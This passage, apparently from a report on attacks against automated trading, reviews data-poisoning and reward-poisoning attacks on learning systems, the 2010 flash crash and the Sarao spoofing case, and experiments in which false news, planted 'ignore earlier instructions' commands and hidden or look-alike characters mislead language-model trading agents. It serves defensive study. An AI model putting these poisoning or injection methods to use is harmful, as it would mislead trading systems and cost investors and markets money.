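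A one-dimensional example shows how much this matters. Let honest messages be numbers spread evenly between −r and r, and suppose the attacker has pushed the average up by D radii. The detector still accepts a fraction 1 − D/2 of the honest messages. These are the ones nearest to the new average, so on average each pulls it back by only D/2 radii (divided by n, as before) instead of D. The combined pull of the honest messages is proportional to (1 − v)(1 − D/2)(D/2), which is at most (1 − v)/4. The attacker's push is proportional to v. Once v passes 20%, the push exceeds the strongest possible pull, and on average nothing stops the drift. By the time the average has moved two radii, the detector rejects every honest message. If the detector had learned from all honest messages, the same 20% share would have moved the average by only a quarter of a radius. At 5%, the shift levels off at 0.11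 radii, compared with 0.05 if the detector had learned from all honest messages.

Kloft and Laskov restore the ceiling with one more rule. The operator tracks the share of honest messages that the detector rejects. If that share passes a limit α, the operator returns to a safe earlier version of the detector and stops the learning. The average shift can then never exceed (v + α(1 − v)) ÷ ((1 − v)(1 − α)) radii. With v at 5% and α at 0.5%, the maximum is 0.058, barely above the original 0.053. If α were 20%, the maximum would be 0.32.

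The rule works only if somebody can tell which rejected messages were honest. A website with a trusted sample of past requests may be able to do this, but it is harder in a market, where nobody labels orders as sincere. A trading firm that uses its current model to screen out "abnormal" days before retraining would have the same weakness as the unprotected detector, because once the model has drifted, it may remove normal days instead.

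### Attackers who watch the learner

The attacker in these calculations places each false message according to where the average is now, which can move the average much farther than repeating a fixed message. In the earlier example, with a memory of 100 and no honest traffic, 200 messages moved the average two radii. If the attacker instead sends 200 copies of one message, prepared in advance at a distance r from the original average, each copy closes 1% of the remaining gap between the average and the message. After all 200, the average has moved only 0.87 radii, and further copies can never move it more than one radius in total.

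Without honest traffic, the attacker could have worked out all 200 positions beforehand. Honest traffic moves the average unpredictably, so a prepared message may lie too far from the average, and the detector rejects it, or closer than necessary, and it shifts the average less than it could have. The attacker can correct for both by watching the detector.

The timing of the corruption also matters. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied classifiers that adjust their parameters slightly after each record. Their attacker could alter a limited number of records in a stream of 400, with every value confined to a fixed range. The attacker knew the whole stream in advance, so it did not have to react to records as they arrived. On three of the four datasets (handwritten digits, pictures of shoes, and spam), attacks that took account of the order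 of the data did more damage than an attack that ignored it or one that simply flipped labels.

The best time to attack depended on the attacker's goal and how the learner weighted its data. If only the final classifier mattered and the learning rate stayed constant or fell slowly, the most damaging changes came near the end of the stream, since the classifier had no time to recover. If the learning rate fell quickly, the early records largely determined the result, so the attacks concentrated there. These learners were also the most vulnerable overall. An attacker who wanted to damage the classifier throughout its use generally did best to start early and, in one version, to reinforce the error with occasional changes later. Wang and Chaudhuri compare this kind of attack to one on a tool that continually predicts share prices. They suggest methods in which no classifier depends heavily on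 a few records, such as averaging the parameters over recent steps, but they did not test this.

A real attacker can't see future data, so the attacker in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) knows only the records that have already arrived and how the learner updates itself. At each step the attacker estimates what future data will look like, plans a series of changes, carries out only the first and then plans again. Engineers call this method model predictive control and use it to run chemical plants and vehicles. The attacker uses it to steer the victim's learning process towards a chosen set of wrong parameters.

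In one simulation, the learner estimated the centres of two clusters of data, which were at −1 and +1. Its estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to move them to −3 and +3. Zhang and colleagues scored each attack by combining the learner's distance from the false target with the size of the changes to the data, totalled over 500 steps, so a lower score meant a better attack. Leaving the data alone scored 3,643. A short-sighted attacker, who chose the best change for each step alone, scored 3,372. The planning attacker scored 1,265, almost the same as the 1,256 scored by a hypothetical attacker who knew all the data in advance.

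The short-sighted attacker failed because it always chose small changes, which carried the lowest immediate penalty but were too weak to outweigh the genuine data. The planner made large changes early on, which carried a higher penalty at first, and then needed only small ones to hold the learner in place. In ten further tests on real datasets, the planner matched the all-knowing attacker in the seven where it could look 80 steps ahead. It did less well in the three where limited computing time restricted it to 20 steps.

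The team also proved that not knowing future data hinders the attacker less as records accumulate. When records are drawn at random from a fixed, finite collection, their upper bound on the attacker's disadvantage shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records seen. Keeping future data secret is therefore a weak defence for a system whose input is public and fairly regular. The proof assumes that the source of the data doesn't change, which isn't true of markets.

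Both studies assume the attacker can alter genuine records before they reach the learner, which outsiders usually can't do. Planning ahead should still help an attacker without that access, but the amount of corruption needed may differ.

### Corrupting the rewards of a trial-and-error learner

Some systems learn by choosing an action and observing the reward. The simplest version is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. The learner repeatedly picks one of several options, receives a reward that varies at random around an unknown average, and learns nothing about the options it didn't pick. Companies use bandit methods to select news articles and advertisements. A trading program could use one to choose between ways to carry out a large order.

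In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) analysed an attacker who sees which option a learner chose and the resulting reward, and can lower that reward before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to choose one particular inferior option in nearly every round. The researchers proved that, for two standard learners, the attacker can achieve this while the sum of the changes grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

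The reason is clearest for a learner that usually picks the option with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random to check its estimates. A well-designed learner makes random picks less often as it gathers data. Suppose there are two options, and every pick is random for the first ten rounds, after which the chance of a random pick in round t is 10/t. The learner then makes about 56 random picks in the first 1,000 rounds and about 125 in the first million. The attacker has to intervene only when a random pick falls on the better option, to keep its average below that of the option the attacker wants chosen. This happens in half of the random picks, or about 28 times in 1,000 rounds and 62 times in a million. If the better option's average reward is 0.5 higher, the total amount the attacker must subtract from rewards rises from roughly 14 to 31, plus a margin for random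 variation, while the number of rounds grows a thousandfold.

The attacker can succeed without knowing the true average rewards. In the attack by Jun and colleagues, the attacker estimates them from the rewards seen so far, with a safety margin that narrows as more data comes in. A simpler attack that subtracts the same amount each time fails if that amount is smaller than the true gap between the best option and the target, and alters the rewards more than necessary if it is much larger.

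The second learner, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), replaces random experiments with a bonus for options it has rarely tried, and is just as vulnerable. With two options, and with the attacker's main setting equal to the typical size of the random variation in rewards, the theorem implies that the learner picks the better option at most about 126 times in a million rounds, with high probability. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) later reduced the total change to rewards needed to attack UCB to a multiple of the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and proved that no attack could do much better. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that reward poisoning also works against learners designed for rewards that an opponent might control. It proves that the total change its attack makes is close to the minimum for an attacker who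 doesn't know which of these learners they face.

An attacker can mislead these learners with little corrupted data because their mistakes affect the data they collect. Once a learner ranks the better option below a worse one, it seldom tries the better option, so it gathers little evidence that could correct the ranking. The attacker has to corrupt only that evidence. If a system instead learned from a full record of how every option would have performed, it would keep receiving corrections, and the attacker would have to intervene in every round.

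An outsider usually can't intercept rewards. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier work for assuming an attacker who can change the reward in any round by any amount. Their attacker can only add a limited number of fake results to the learner's history, each within a plausible range, as someone might by posting false reviews. They prove that this attacker can still make several kinds of bandit learner choose the attacker's option in nearly all rounds, with total corruption that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Of these results, this is the closest to what an outsider could do, although it applies only where the learner accepts feedback from strangers.

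A trading program that learns from its own profits does not take feedback from strangers in this way, but a rival can influence its results by trading with it. The rival could lose to the program on purpose to raise the reward for the option it wants the program to choose. Jun and colleagues point out that the cost of doing so grows in direct proportion to time, because a successful attack makes the program choose that option almost every round, and the rival has to pay almost every round. It is cheaper to make the program lose on the rare occasions when it tries something else, but the rival would have to recognise those few trades among everyone else's and move the price against them in time.

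## How automated trading destabilises itself without an attacker

A trader who teaches a program to overreact to price moves does serious harm only if the market then amplifies the resulting trades. Markets can amplify trades without any attacker, and even without programs that learn. The best-documented case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered in just over half an hour.

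The main official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, published that September by the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, and the SEC, which regulates share trading. Their staff describe how liquidity collapsed in one futures contract and, within minutes, in individual shares.

The contract was the E-mini, which is worth $50 times the S&P 500 share index. A seller gains $50 for every point the index falls, so an investor who owns many shares can sell E-minis to protect against a general fall. The E-mini trades on a single electronic exchange run by CME, and no trader there has a duty to keep offering to buy or sell.

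### A sale tied to volume

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, with volatility already high and liquidity thinning, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. CFTC and SEC staff found that the same firm had taken more than five hours to sell a similar amount on one occasion in the previous 12 months.

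Tying sales to volume is a common way to avoid overwhelming a market, because high volume usually means many buyers. But the program's own sales add to the volume that sets its pace, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose other traders exchange 20,000 contracts a minute whatever the program does, and the program starts by selling 9% of that, or 1,800. If short-term traders pass these contracts on so that each changes hands five times within the minute, each sale adds five contracts to the volume and leads the program to sell another 0.45 in the next minute. The loop gain is then 0.45, and sales level off at 1,800 ÷ (1 − 0.45), or about 3,300 a minute. If each contract changes hands ten times, the gain is 0.9 and sales climb towards 18,000 a minute, even though no more investors want to buy.

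These numbers are invented, and the real program did not increase its selling uncontrollably like this. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, an average of about 2,700 a minute. But the example shows why trading volume was a poor guide to how much selling the market could absorb.

### Fast traders and vanishing buyers

Several groups bought what the program sold. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues analysed every E-mini trade from that day and the three days before, using data that identified the accounts on both sides. They found traders who bought and sold all day while holding little, and called the 16 most active High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. The High Frequency Traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never more than 1,500. During the fall, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than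 long-term buyers bought, several times what the two groups together had ever been willing to hold.

Most of the difference went to other traders, many of whom were probably buying futures and selling the corresponding shares at the same time. These trades keep prices in the two markets in line, but they also carried the selling pressure from futures into shares.

According to the CFTC and SEC account, the fast traders soon sold about 2,000 contracts, between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., while the price fell about 3%. Then they traded mostly with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200 contracts. The agencies' staff called this a "hot-potato" effect. It reinforced the volume loop because the sell program counted these trades as activity and sold faster.

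Meanwhile, buyers were leaving, and by 2:45:28 buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1% of that morning's level. A falling price makes buying riskier, so traders cancel their buy orders, and sellers then have to accept lower prices to find buyers. This feedback loop in liquidity pushed the price down another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the statistical relationship between fast traders' buying and selling and price changes was almost the same during the crash as on ordinary days. Fast traders tended to buy in the same second that prices rose and for a few seconds afterwards, and to sell when prices fell. By about ten seconds after a price change, the pattern had reversed. Market makers normally did the opposite within each second, buying as prices fell, but their pattern changed during the crash.

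The fast traders could still have done harm, because the loop gain also rises when the order book empties and each sale moves the price further. The same program may therefore be stable at 11 a.m. and unstable at 2:45 p.m. The study can't show how much the gain rose, because its data included completed trades but not cancelled orders.

### The five-second pause and the collapse in shares

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at CME stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had designed it for stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. One stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next, and the safeguard acts when such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, which was then a little over half a percent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade. An auction then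 set a new opening price, as at the start of a trading day.

When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise, even though the mutual fund's program kept selling. By about 2:51 p.m. it had sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts, more than it had sold before the pause. The fund's selling alone therefore can't explain the fall. Other traders had become more willing to buy, and the pause may have given them time to return, though we can't tell from one event what would have happened without the pause.

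CME Group's account describes how shares in three large companies, Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture, kept falling after futures prices had started to recover. The New York Stock Exchange switched each of them to slower, partly manual trading, at times between 2:45:52 and 2:50:36. Orders then went to other exchanges, where there were possibly even fewer buyers, and the shares fell further. CME has an interest in showing that the trouble in shares had separate causes, but the timings support its account on this point.

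The CFTC and SEC staff attributed much of this second collapse to the trading firms' own safety measures. Many firms had set their systems to pause automatically after an unusually large price move, so that staff could check the data and the firm's risk. Some firms resumed quickly, some offered to trade only at much worse prices, and others withdrew. Each pause made sense for the individual firm, but together the pauses removed the buyers that other firms' systems relied on. Prices then moved further, triggering more pauses.

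Some sell orders had no genuine buyers and matched "stub quotes", offers to buy at absurd prices such as one cent, which market makers had posted only to satisfy a formal duty to quote. Ordinary investors' stop orders added to the selling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. By 3:08, the E-mini was close to its pre-drop price, and most shares had recovered too.

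| Stage | What the automated systems responded to | How the response fed back |
|---|---|---|
| Large sale | Trading volume | Sales raised volume, which led to faster sales |
| Fast trading | Unwanted holdings and falling prices | Resales added to volume and pushed prices down |
| Futures order book | Rising risk | Cancelled buy orders made each sale move the price further |
| Individual shares | Large or suspicious price moves | Firms' safety pauses removed buyers and caused larger moves |

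### The dispute over the cause

CME objected to the official account, which treats the mutual fund's sale as the trigger. In a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the exchange said the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and less than 9% of volume while the selling program ran. It described the sale as legitimate hedging and said market sentiment was evident well before the selling began.

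The 1.3% figure is accurate but misleading as a measure of selling pressure. If two traders pass one contract back and forth a hundred times, volume rises by a hundred contracts, but neither trader can absorb a large sale. It is better to compare the program's sales with what buyers were prepared to hold. The 35,000 contracts the program sold before the pause were about equal to the entire excess of long-term selling over long-term buying in the same period. CME's claim about the conditions beforehand is better supported, since the regulators also describe the market as unusually volatile and short of liquidity.

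Researchers have also disagreed about how the program traded. The market data company Nanex argued that the program never sold directly to waiting buyers, but placed offers for others to accept. This would make it a less obvious cause of the fall. But as Kirilenko and colleagues note in their review of the dispute, Menkveld and Yueshen examined the program's own trades and found that about half its orders were market orders, which accept the best price available. Menkveld and Yueshen also argued that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down. If so, traders who would normally have bought cheap futures and sold shares had less reason to do so.

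An earlier draft of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) concluded that fast traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The published version stresses that their behaviour did not change. Both statements can be true, for the reason given above, but a reader of only the later abstract might easily think that the paper had cleared fast traders of blame. The study is also not fully independent of the official report, whose account of the E-mini drew partly on a preliminary version of the same analysis.

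### What the Sarao case shows

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities accused another trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of contributing to it. Sarao traded E-minis from London. The CFTC (2015) complaint describes a program that typically placed four to six very large sell orders at once, each one price step from the next. This was spoofing, aimed at the people and programs that read the order book.

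On the day of the crash, Sarao's program ran for more than two hours and applied close to $200 million of downward pressure, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 7156-15* (2015). The criminal complaint, as quoted by the broker Themis Trading, puts his orders at 20% to 29% of the sell side of the book. He also changed orders for more than 20 million contracts that day, compared with fewer than 19 million for everyone else combined.

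Sarao's orders made up 20% to 29% of the offers to sell, which is too large a share to dismiss, but they leave much of the imbalance unexplained. According to the criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, sellers were offering more than twice as many contracts as buyers wanted by early afternoon. Without his orders, they would still have been offering at least 1.4 times as many. This assumes that nobody else reacted to his orders. Some traders probably did, since spoofing is meant to make them react, and no one has a reliable count of the buy orders they cancelled as a result.

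The timing also casts some doubt on the view that Sarao caused the crash. His program stopped at about 2:40 p.m. New York time, eight minutes after the mutual fund's sale began and five minutes before the market reached its low, so the steepest part of the fall came after his large orders had gone. He could still have helped to drive buyers away beforehand, which is roughly what the authorities alleged.

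The CFTC complaint lists 12 example days on which Sarao's orders affected prices, including the two days before the crash and others in 2011 and 2014. Only one of the 12 had a flash crash, so the technique was evidently not enough to cause one under most conditions, although it may have mattered more in a market that was already fragile.

Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, according to his lawyers at Dechert. Neither offence requires proof that the defendant caused a crash. In a civil settlement (CFTC, *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay*, 2016), he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book and creating artificial prices on several days, including 6 May 2010, and agreed to pay more than $38 million. His admission is weaker evidence about what caused the crash than findings from a contested trial would have been, because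 no opposing expert tested it. When a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in 2020, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) still reported only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

The case therefore shows that one outsider could place false data in front of most of the market for hours, but not that the crash depended on him. It is also not evidence of data poisoning, because neither the charges nor the official account identifies a program that learned from his orders and later behaved differently.

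### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

A more recent collapse, in cryptocurrency markets, began with borrowed money. On 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices, which had already been falling, dropped sharply. Bitcoin fell from above $120,000 to below $105,000 within the day. The data service CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of positions, held by about 1.6 million traders, that exchanges forcibly closed in 24 hours. It warned that the true total was probably higher because Binance, the largest exchange, did not report every forced closure. The traders' own losses were much smaller than the total value of these positions because most of them had borrowed heavily.

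Automated selling can feed on itself even if none of the programs involved predicts or learns anything. A trader who puts up $1,000 can control $10,000 of bitcoin through a futures contract. If the price falls by almost 10%, the deposit is nearly gone, and the exchange's software closes the position by selling. Suppose every 1% fall forces exchanges to sell $400 million, and a sale of $500 million lowers the price by 1%. Each fall then causes another 0.8 times as large (a loop gain of 0.8), so the decline eventually stops. If half the buyers withdraw, the same sales move the price twice as far and the gain rises to 1.6. The cascade then continues until most of the indebted traders' positions have been closed or new buyers arrive.

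Exchanges added to the pressure when they ran short of money to cover losing positions. Some, including Hyperliquid, used automatic deleveraging, which closes the positions of traders on the winning side. This protects the exchange, but it can harm a market maker that has bought on one exchange and sold on another to balance its risk. If one exchange closes the winning half, the market maker is left holding the losing half with nothing to offset it, and its safest response is to stop trading.

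The price feeds caused the most controversy. Binance let customers use certain tokens as collateral, including USDe, which is designed to stay near $1. It valued these tokens largely by their price on its own exchange. When USDe fell to about $0.65 there while staying close to $1 on some other markets, accounts that held it suddenly appeared to have too little collateral, and their owners lost positions.

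Binance had announced days earlier that it would change how it valued two of the other affected tokens, and some traders alleged that somebody had deliberately exploited the weakness before the change took effect. Binance replied that the wider market reached its low at about 21:20 UTC, whereas the severe drop in the tokens came after 21:36. If those times are right, the faulty prices could not have started the main crash, though they could have added to the losses. Binance had an obvious interest in this account, and it paid affected customers about $283 million in compensation, but a sequence of public trades is easier to check than a claim about somebody's motives. Nobody has publicly proved who, if anyone, planned the sales.

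Even if an attack were proven, it would not have been data poisoning, because the exchange's software followed fixed rules rather than learning from data. An attacker could still have triggered a high-gain feedback loop cheaply, by moving the price of one small token so that the software sold much larger holdings of other assets.

### Whether learning makes programs react alike

Fixed rules were enough to amplify both crashes. Learning could increase the amplification if it led many programs to the same strategy. Firms often train on the same price history, buy data from the same suppliers and judge models by similar measures, so their models may make the same mistakes.

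The effect depends on which strategy they share, but a mixture of strategies is safer than agreement on either one. In a hypothetical market of 100 equally large trading programs, each program that follows price moves adds 0.012 to the market's loop gain, and each one that bets on a reversal subtracts the same amount. With 80 programs following price moves and 20 betting on reversals, the gain is 0.72, so an outside shock of 1% grows to about 3.6%. If retraining turns ten of those 20 into followers, the gain rises to 0.96 and the same shock grows to 25%. If all 100 become followers, the gain is 1.2 and the shock grows without limit. If they all learn to bet on reversals, the gain is −1.2 and prices swing back and forth by growing amounts.

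Crowded trades, in which many funds follow similar strategies, have long caused trouble in markets. In August 2007, many hedge funds that used statistical models to choose shares lost money at the same time, although the overall share market moved little. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of buying recent losers and selling recent winners. It lost almost 7% in three days and regained most of that on the fourth. They inferred that one or more funds had sold a large portfolio quickly, which caused losses at funds with similar holdings and forced them to sell too. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they could not see the funds' positions. It also assumes that the funds had borrowed, since a fund without debt can wait for prices to recover.

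Central banks have applied the same reasoning to newer models. The Bank of England warned in a 2025 report that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to take more correlated positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. In a February 2025 speech, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described a scenario in which AI agents told to maximise profit converge on strategies that feed bubbles and crashes. Neither reported a crash that similar learning systems had caused.

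The experimental evidence is more mixed. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes a simulated market in which trial-and-error learners came to behave as though they had agreed not to compete, without communicating or being instructed to do so. This is good evidence that separate systems can learn the same habit. However, the habit was to trade less aggressively on what they knew, which made prices less informative but is quite different from a rush to sell. We therefore cannot tell from convergence alone whether the gain will rise.

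Language models also showed no simple tendency to herd. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic laboratory studies in which each participant has some private information and can see what earlier participants did. The models relied more on their own information than people had, and followed the crowd less. Explicit guidance to maximise profit, though, could lead them to herd when herding was profitable. A trading firm would presumably give its agents that goal. The experiment also lacked debt, forced sales and a live order book, which caused much of the damage in 2010 and 2025.

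Evidence from real markets suggests that similar programs are not always dangerous. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud et al., 2014) studied several years of currency trading, using data that distinguished computer trades from human ones. The programs' strategies appeared to be highly correlated, but on average this did not make the market work worse, and prices became more efficient in some respects. One reason may be that many of the programs were correcting the same small pricing errors, which reduces disturbances by pushing prices back towards sensible values.

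Speed can help for the same reason, because a fast trader who bets against an error limits how far it spreads. *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard et al., 2018) found that fast traders usually absorbed selling pressure when a single share moved violently, and found little evidence that they caused such moves. But when several shares moved violently at once, fast traders on balance added to the pressure. Their average behaviour on ordinary days, or even during violent moves in one share, is therefore a poor guide to what they do in the rare event that concerns regulators.

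Corrupting one firm's model is therefore most useful to an attacker when many others would follow its trades and few have the money to oppose them. The crashes described here show that debt, disappearing buyers and safety rules that all respond to the same falling price can push a market's gain past 1 without any learning, so a poisoned program would only have to make the first sale. None of these crashes shows learned parameters pushing the gain past 1.

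## False signals fed to trading programs

A false news report can make many trading programs sell at once without changing what any of them has learned. If enough other traders react to the falling price by selling, they can push it down further and prompt more selling, as happened in the flash crash of 2010. False reports have moved share prices several times, and researchers have tested how trading programs respond to false orders, headlines and social media posts.

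### Three false reports that moved share prices

On 23 April 2013, hackers calling themselves the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, cite an estimate that the S&P 500 lost $136 billion, about 1% of its value, within three minutes. Prices recovered within minutes once the Associated Press and the White House denied the story.

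On 22 May 2023, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, partly through accounts that had paid for verification badges. The S&P 500 dipped about 0.3% and recovered within minutes.

A false headline on 7 April 2025 had a much larger effect. Share prices were falling steeply because of new US tariffs when news outlets and social media accounts reported that a White House adviser had said the president was considering pausing them for 90 days. Within minutes the S&P 500 swung from a loss on the day to a gain of more than 3%, then fell back after the White House called the report false. The headline appears to have been an error rather than an attack, probably a misreading of a television interview. Two days later the president did announce a 90-day pause and the index rose more than 9% in a day, so traders had been right to expect such news to move prices.

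The speed of these price moves is consistent with trading by programs, which people often blame, but it doesn't establish that programs caused them. A person who reads an alarming headline can sell index futures within seconds, and three minutes is long enough for thousands of people to do so. In April 2025, television carried the false report, so many human traders saw it at about the same time as any program did. The movement of an index doesn't show who traded first, but records that identify the account behind each trade could, like those Kirilenko and colleagues used for the 2010 crash.

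Prices began to recover soon after correct information arrived, which suggests that the loop gain was below 1 on all three days. With a gain above 1, a denial alone would probably not have stopped the selling. The gain could still have been high. If it was 0.8, the false tweet of 2013 directly caused only a fifth of the 1% fall, and traders reacting to the falling price caused the rest. If it was 0.2, the tweet directly caused four-fifths of the fall.

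An outsider can also profit from a false report without trading programs. University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes the case of Farmland Partners, in which the people behind a false report bet against the company's shares before publishing it. Programs would matter if they made such a scheme cheaper or made the share price fall further than human readers would have.

### Models that read prices and orders

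The earliest experiments with false signals attacked models that take numerical inputs. In 2020, Goldblum and others used an algorithm to search for fake orders that would mislead a price-forecasting model, and the result closely resembled spoofing. In *Adversarial trading*, Miot (2021) tested deceptive data on a simulated order book and found that it could harm some traders in that simplified market.

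An attacker trying to fool a photo classifier can work out exactly which pixels to change because the photo already exists. A trading model's next input depends on prices that nobody knows yet, so an attacker can't tailor changes to it in advance. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) addresses this with a universal perturbation, a single small pattern of changes, computed from past data, that pushes the forecast in a chosen direction whatever the market does next.

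A simple model shows why such a pattern can exist. It multiplies each of 20 recent price changes by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. An attacker who adds 0.01 percentage points to each change with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from each of the others raises the forecast by 20 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.02 points, whatever the price changes were. A forecast of −0.01% becomes +0.01%, and the program buys instead of selling. The same kind of pattern can also work on neural networks, although they are more complicated.

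The researchers tested their method on real share data with three forecasting models, including cases where the attacker did not know the model. A single pattern that fools several models is more worrying than a separate pattern for each, because it could make different firms' programs make mistakes at the same time. But the attacker in this study alters market data on its way to the program. An outsider would have to create each false price with real trades, and other traders might respond and spoil the pattern.

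Text is easy to fake. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes how researchers misled share-price models in an experiment by quoting an influential person's tweet and altering a word or two. The attack needed only a public account, with no access to an investor's model or data.

### Trading agents that read the news

Newer trading agents use language models to read news and choose trades directly. According to Wang and Saxena, the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside agents of this kind to their accounts in 2026. The two researchers tested how easily a false post could sway an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. For each of 15 US stocks, the agent received recent prices, technical indicators, its current position and some news, then chose to buy, sell or hold. The researchers added a few false sentences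 to the news and checked whether the action or the quantity changed. As a control, they repeated each decision ten times without false text, and all 150 runs matched the original decision.

False information changed 62% of decisions on average. Commands planted in the text, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, changed only 14%. A planted command conflicts with the owner's instructions, whereas a false report is the kind of material the owner told the agent to act on. Two short messages changed the decision for every stock in every run. One claimed the chief executive had been arrested overnight, and the other claimed the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue.

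Removing either the named source or the urgent phrasing from the arrest story cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, although the researchers tested this on only one stock. Genuine breaking news also has named sources and urgent phrasing, so a filter that blocked every report with both would block real news too.

The effect also depended on what the agent was about to do. A fake panel of technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have done nothing, but only 12% when it was about to buy. In a smaller test, the false news made no difference when the agent already owned the stock, because it was about to sell anyway. Thousands of agents with different holdings would therefore probably not all respond to a headline the same way, even if they used the same model.

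The 12 strongest false reports, placed among genuine headlines, changed between 46% and 72% of decisions by four other models from three companies. In a separate test, GPT-5, a larger OpenAI model that is now more than a year old, changed its decision in 45% of cases. It ignored the arrest story when it had no position in a stock, but often acted on the story when it did. Newer models may respond differently.

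These experiments start after the attacker's text has reached the agent, so they provide little evidence of how often a stranger's post would get that far. They also never show the agent a denial. Adding up to 240 other headlines did not weaken a false story's effect, but the added headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the story. In 2013, denials followed within minutes, though an agent that acts in seconds could still sell before they arrived.

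An attacker can also deceive a program with text that looks harmless to a person. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) describes headlines with malicious content that human readers can't see but a language model still processes. According to Wang and Saxena, the methods included hidden text and letters from other alphabets that look like ordinary ones. One day of altered headlines lowered a simulated trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points, the worst result across nine language models. Having an editor check the headlines on a screen wouldn't prevent this, because they would look normal.

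### False news over weeks

A single changed decision may not matter much, so two other teams supplied false news repeatedly. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a trading agent on 60 days of Bitcoin data from March and April 2023. Each day their system altered small details in genuine news, such as a figure or cause, kept the versions that were hardest to detect, and favoured the kinds of change that had worked before. The altered news changed the agent's decision on 16 of the 60 days (26.67%).

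Unlike an outsider, this attacker could see the agent's returns and decisions, and could edit the agent's instructions to encourage overconfidence or fear of loss. Without those edits, the attacker changed 14 decisions instead of 16, so the false news accounted for most of the effect. But false news made up 69% of the items the agent retrieved, which is an unusually high share.

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave trading agents $5,000 each and replayed a month of prices for about 100 large US-listed companies. One type of agent chose freely which information to look up and what to do next. It earned 7.81% without news and 11.59% with genuine news, but only 5.26% when the researchers fed it a coordinated series of false stories. With both genuine and false news, it had more than three-quarters of its money in a single stock at some point.

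Another type of agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83% when it was fed false news. Yan and colleagues call this close to its normal result, but they report no matching run without the false stories. In their other experiments, agents of this type earned 0.91% and 0.99% without an attack. We therefore can't tell whether the fixed steps protected the agent or the false news happened to raise its return.

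The largest loss came from a different attack, which corrupted the agent's record of what it owned. The agent followed the fixed sequence of steps, but at every step its record showed that it still held some shares, so it sold them again and again. Because the simulation allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares), the agent built up an enormous bet on falling prices and lost 61% of its money as prices rose. It could not correct the error because its own sales never appeared in the figures it received. This attack required access to the agent's software, so an outsider could not carry it out with a news story.

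### Fabricated articles in a team of agents

Some trading systems divide the work among several agents in the hope that one will catch another's mistakes. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of this idea. In its main system, all the agents are language models, and the more important roles used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Analysts summarise prices, company accounts, news and social media. Two researchers argue for and against buying, a trader proposes a decision, and a risk manager makes the final one.

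The researchers ran the system on Bitcoin and four large US technology-related stocks for the 61 trading days of January to March 2026, which gave 305 daily decisions. This period came after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have seen these prices in training. Each attack aimed to make the system either buy or sell. The researchers measured the attack success rate only on decisions that would otherwise have been different, which left 183 decisions for buy attacks and 225 for sell attacks.

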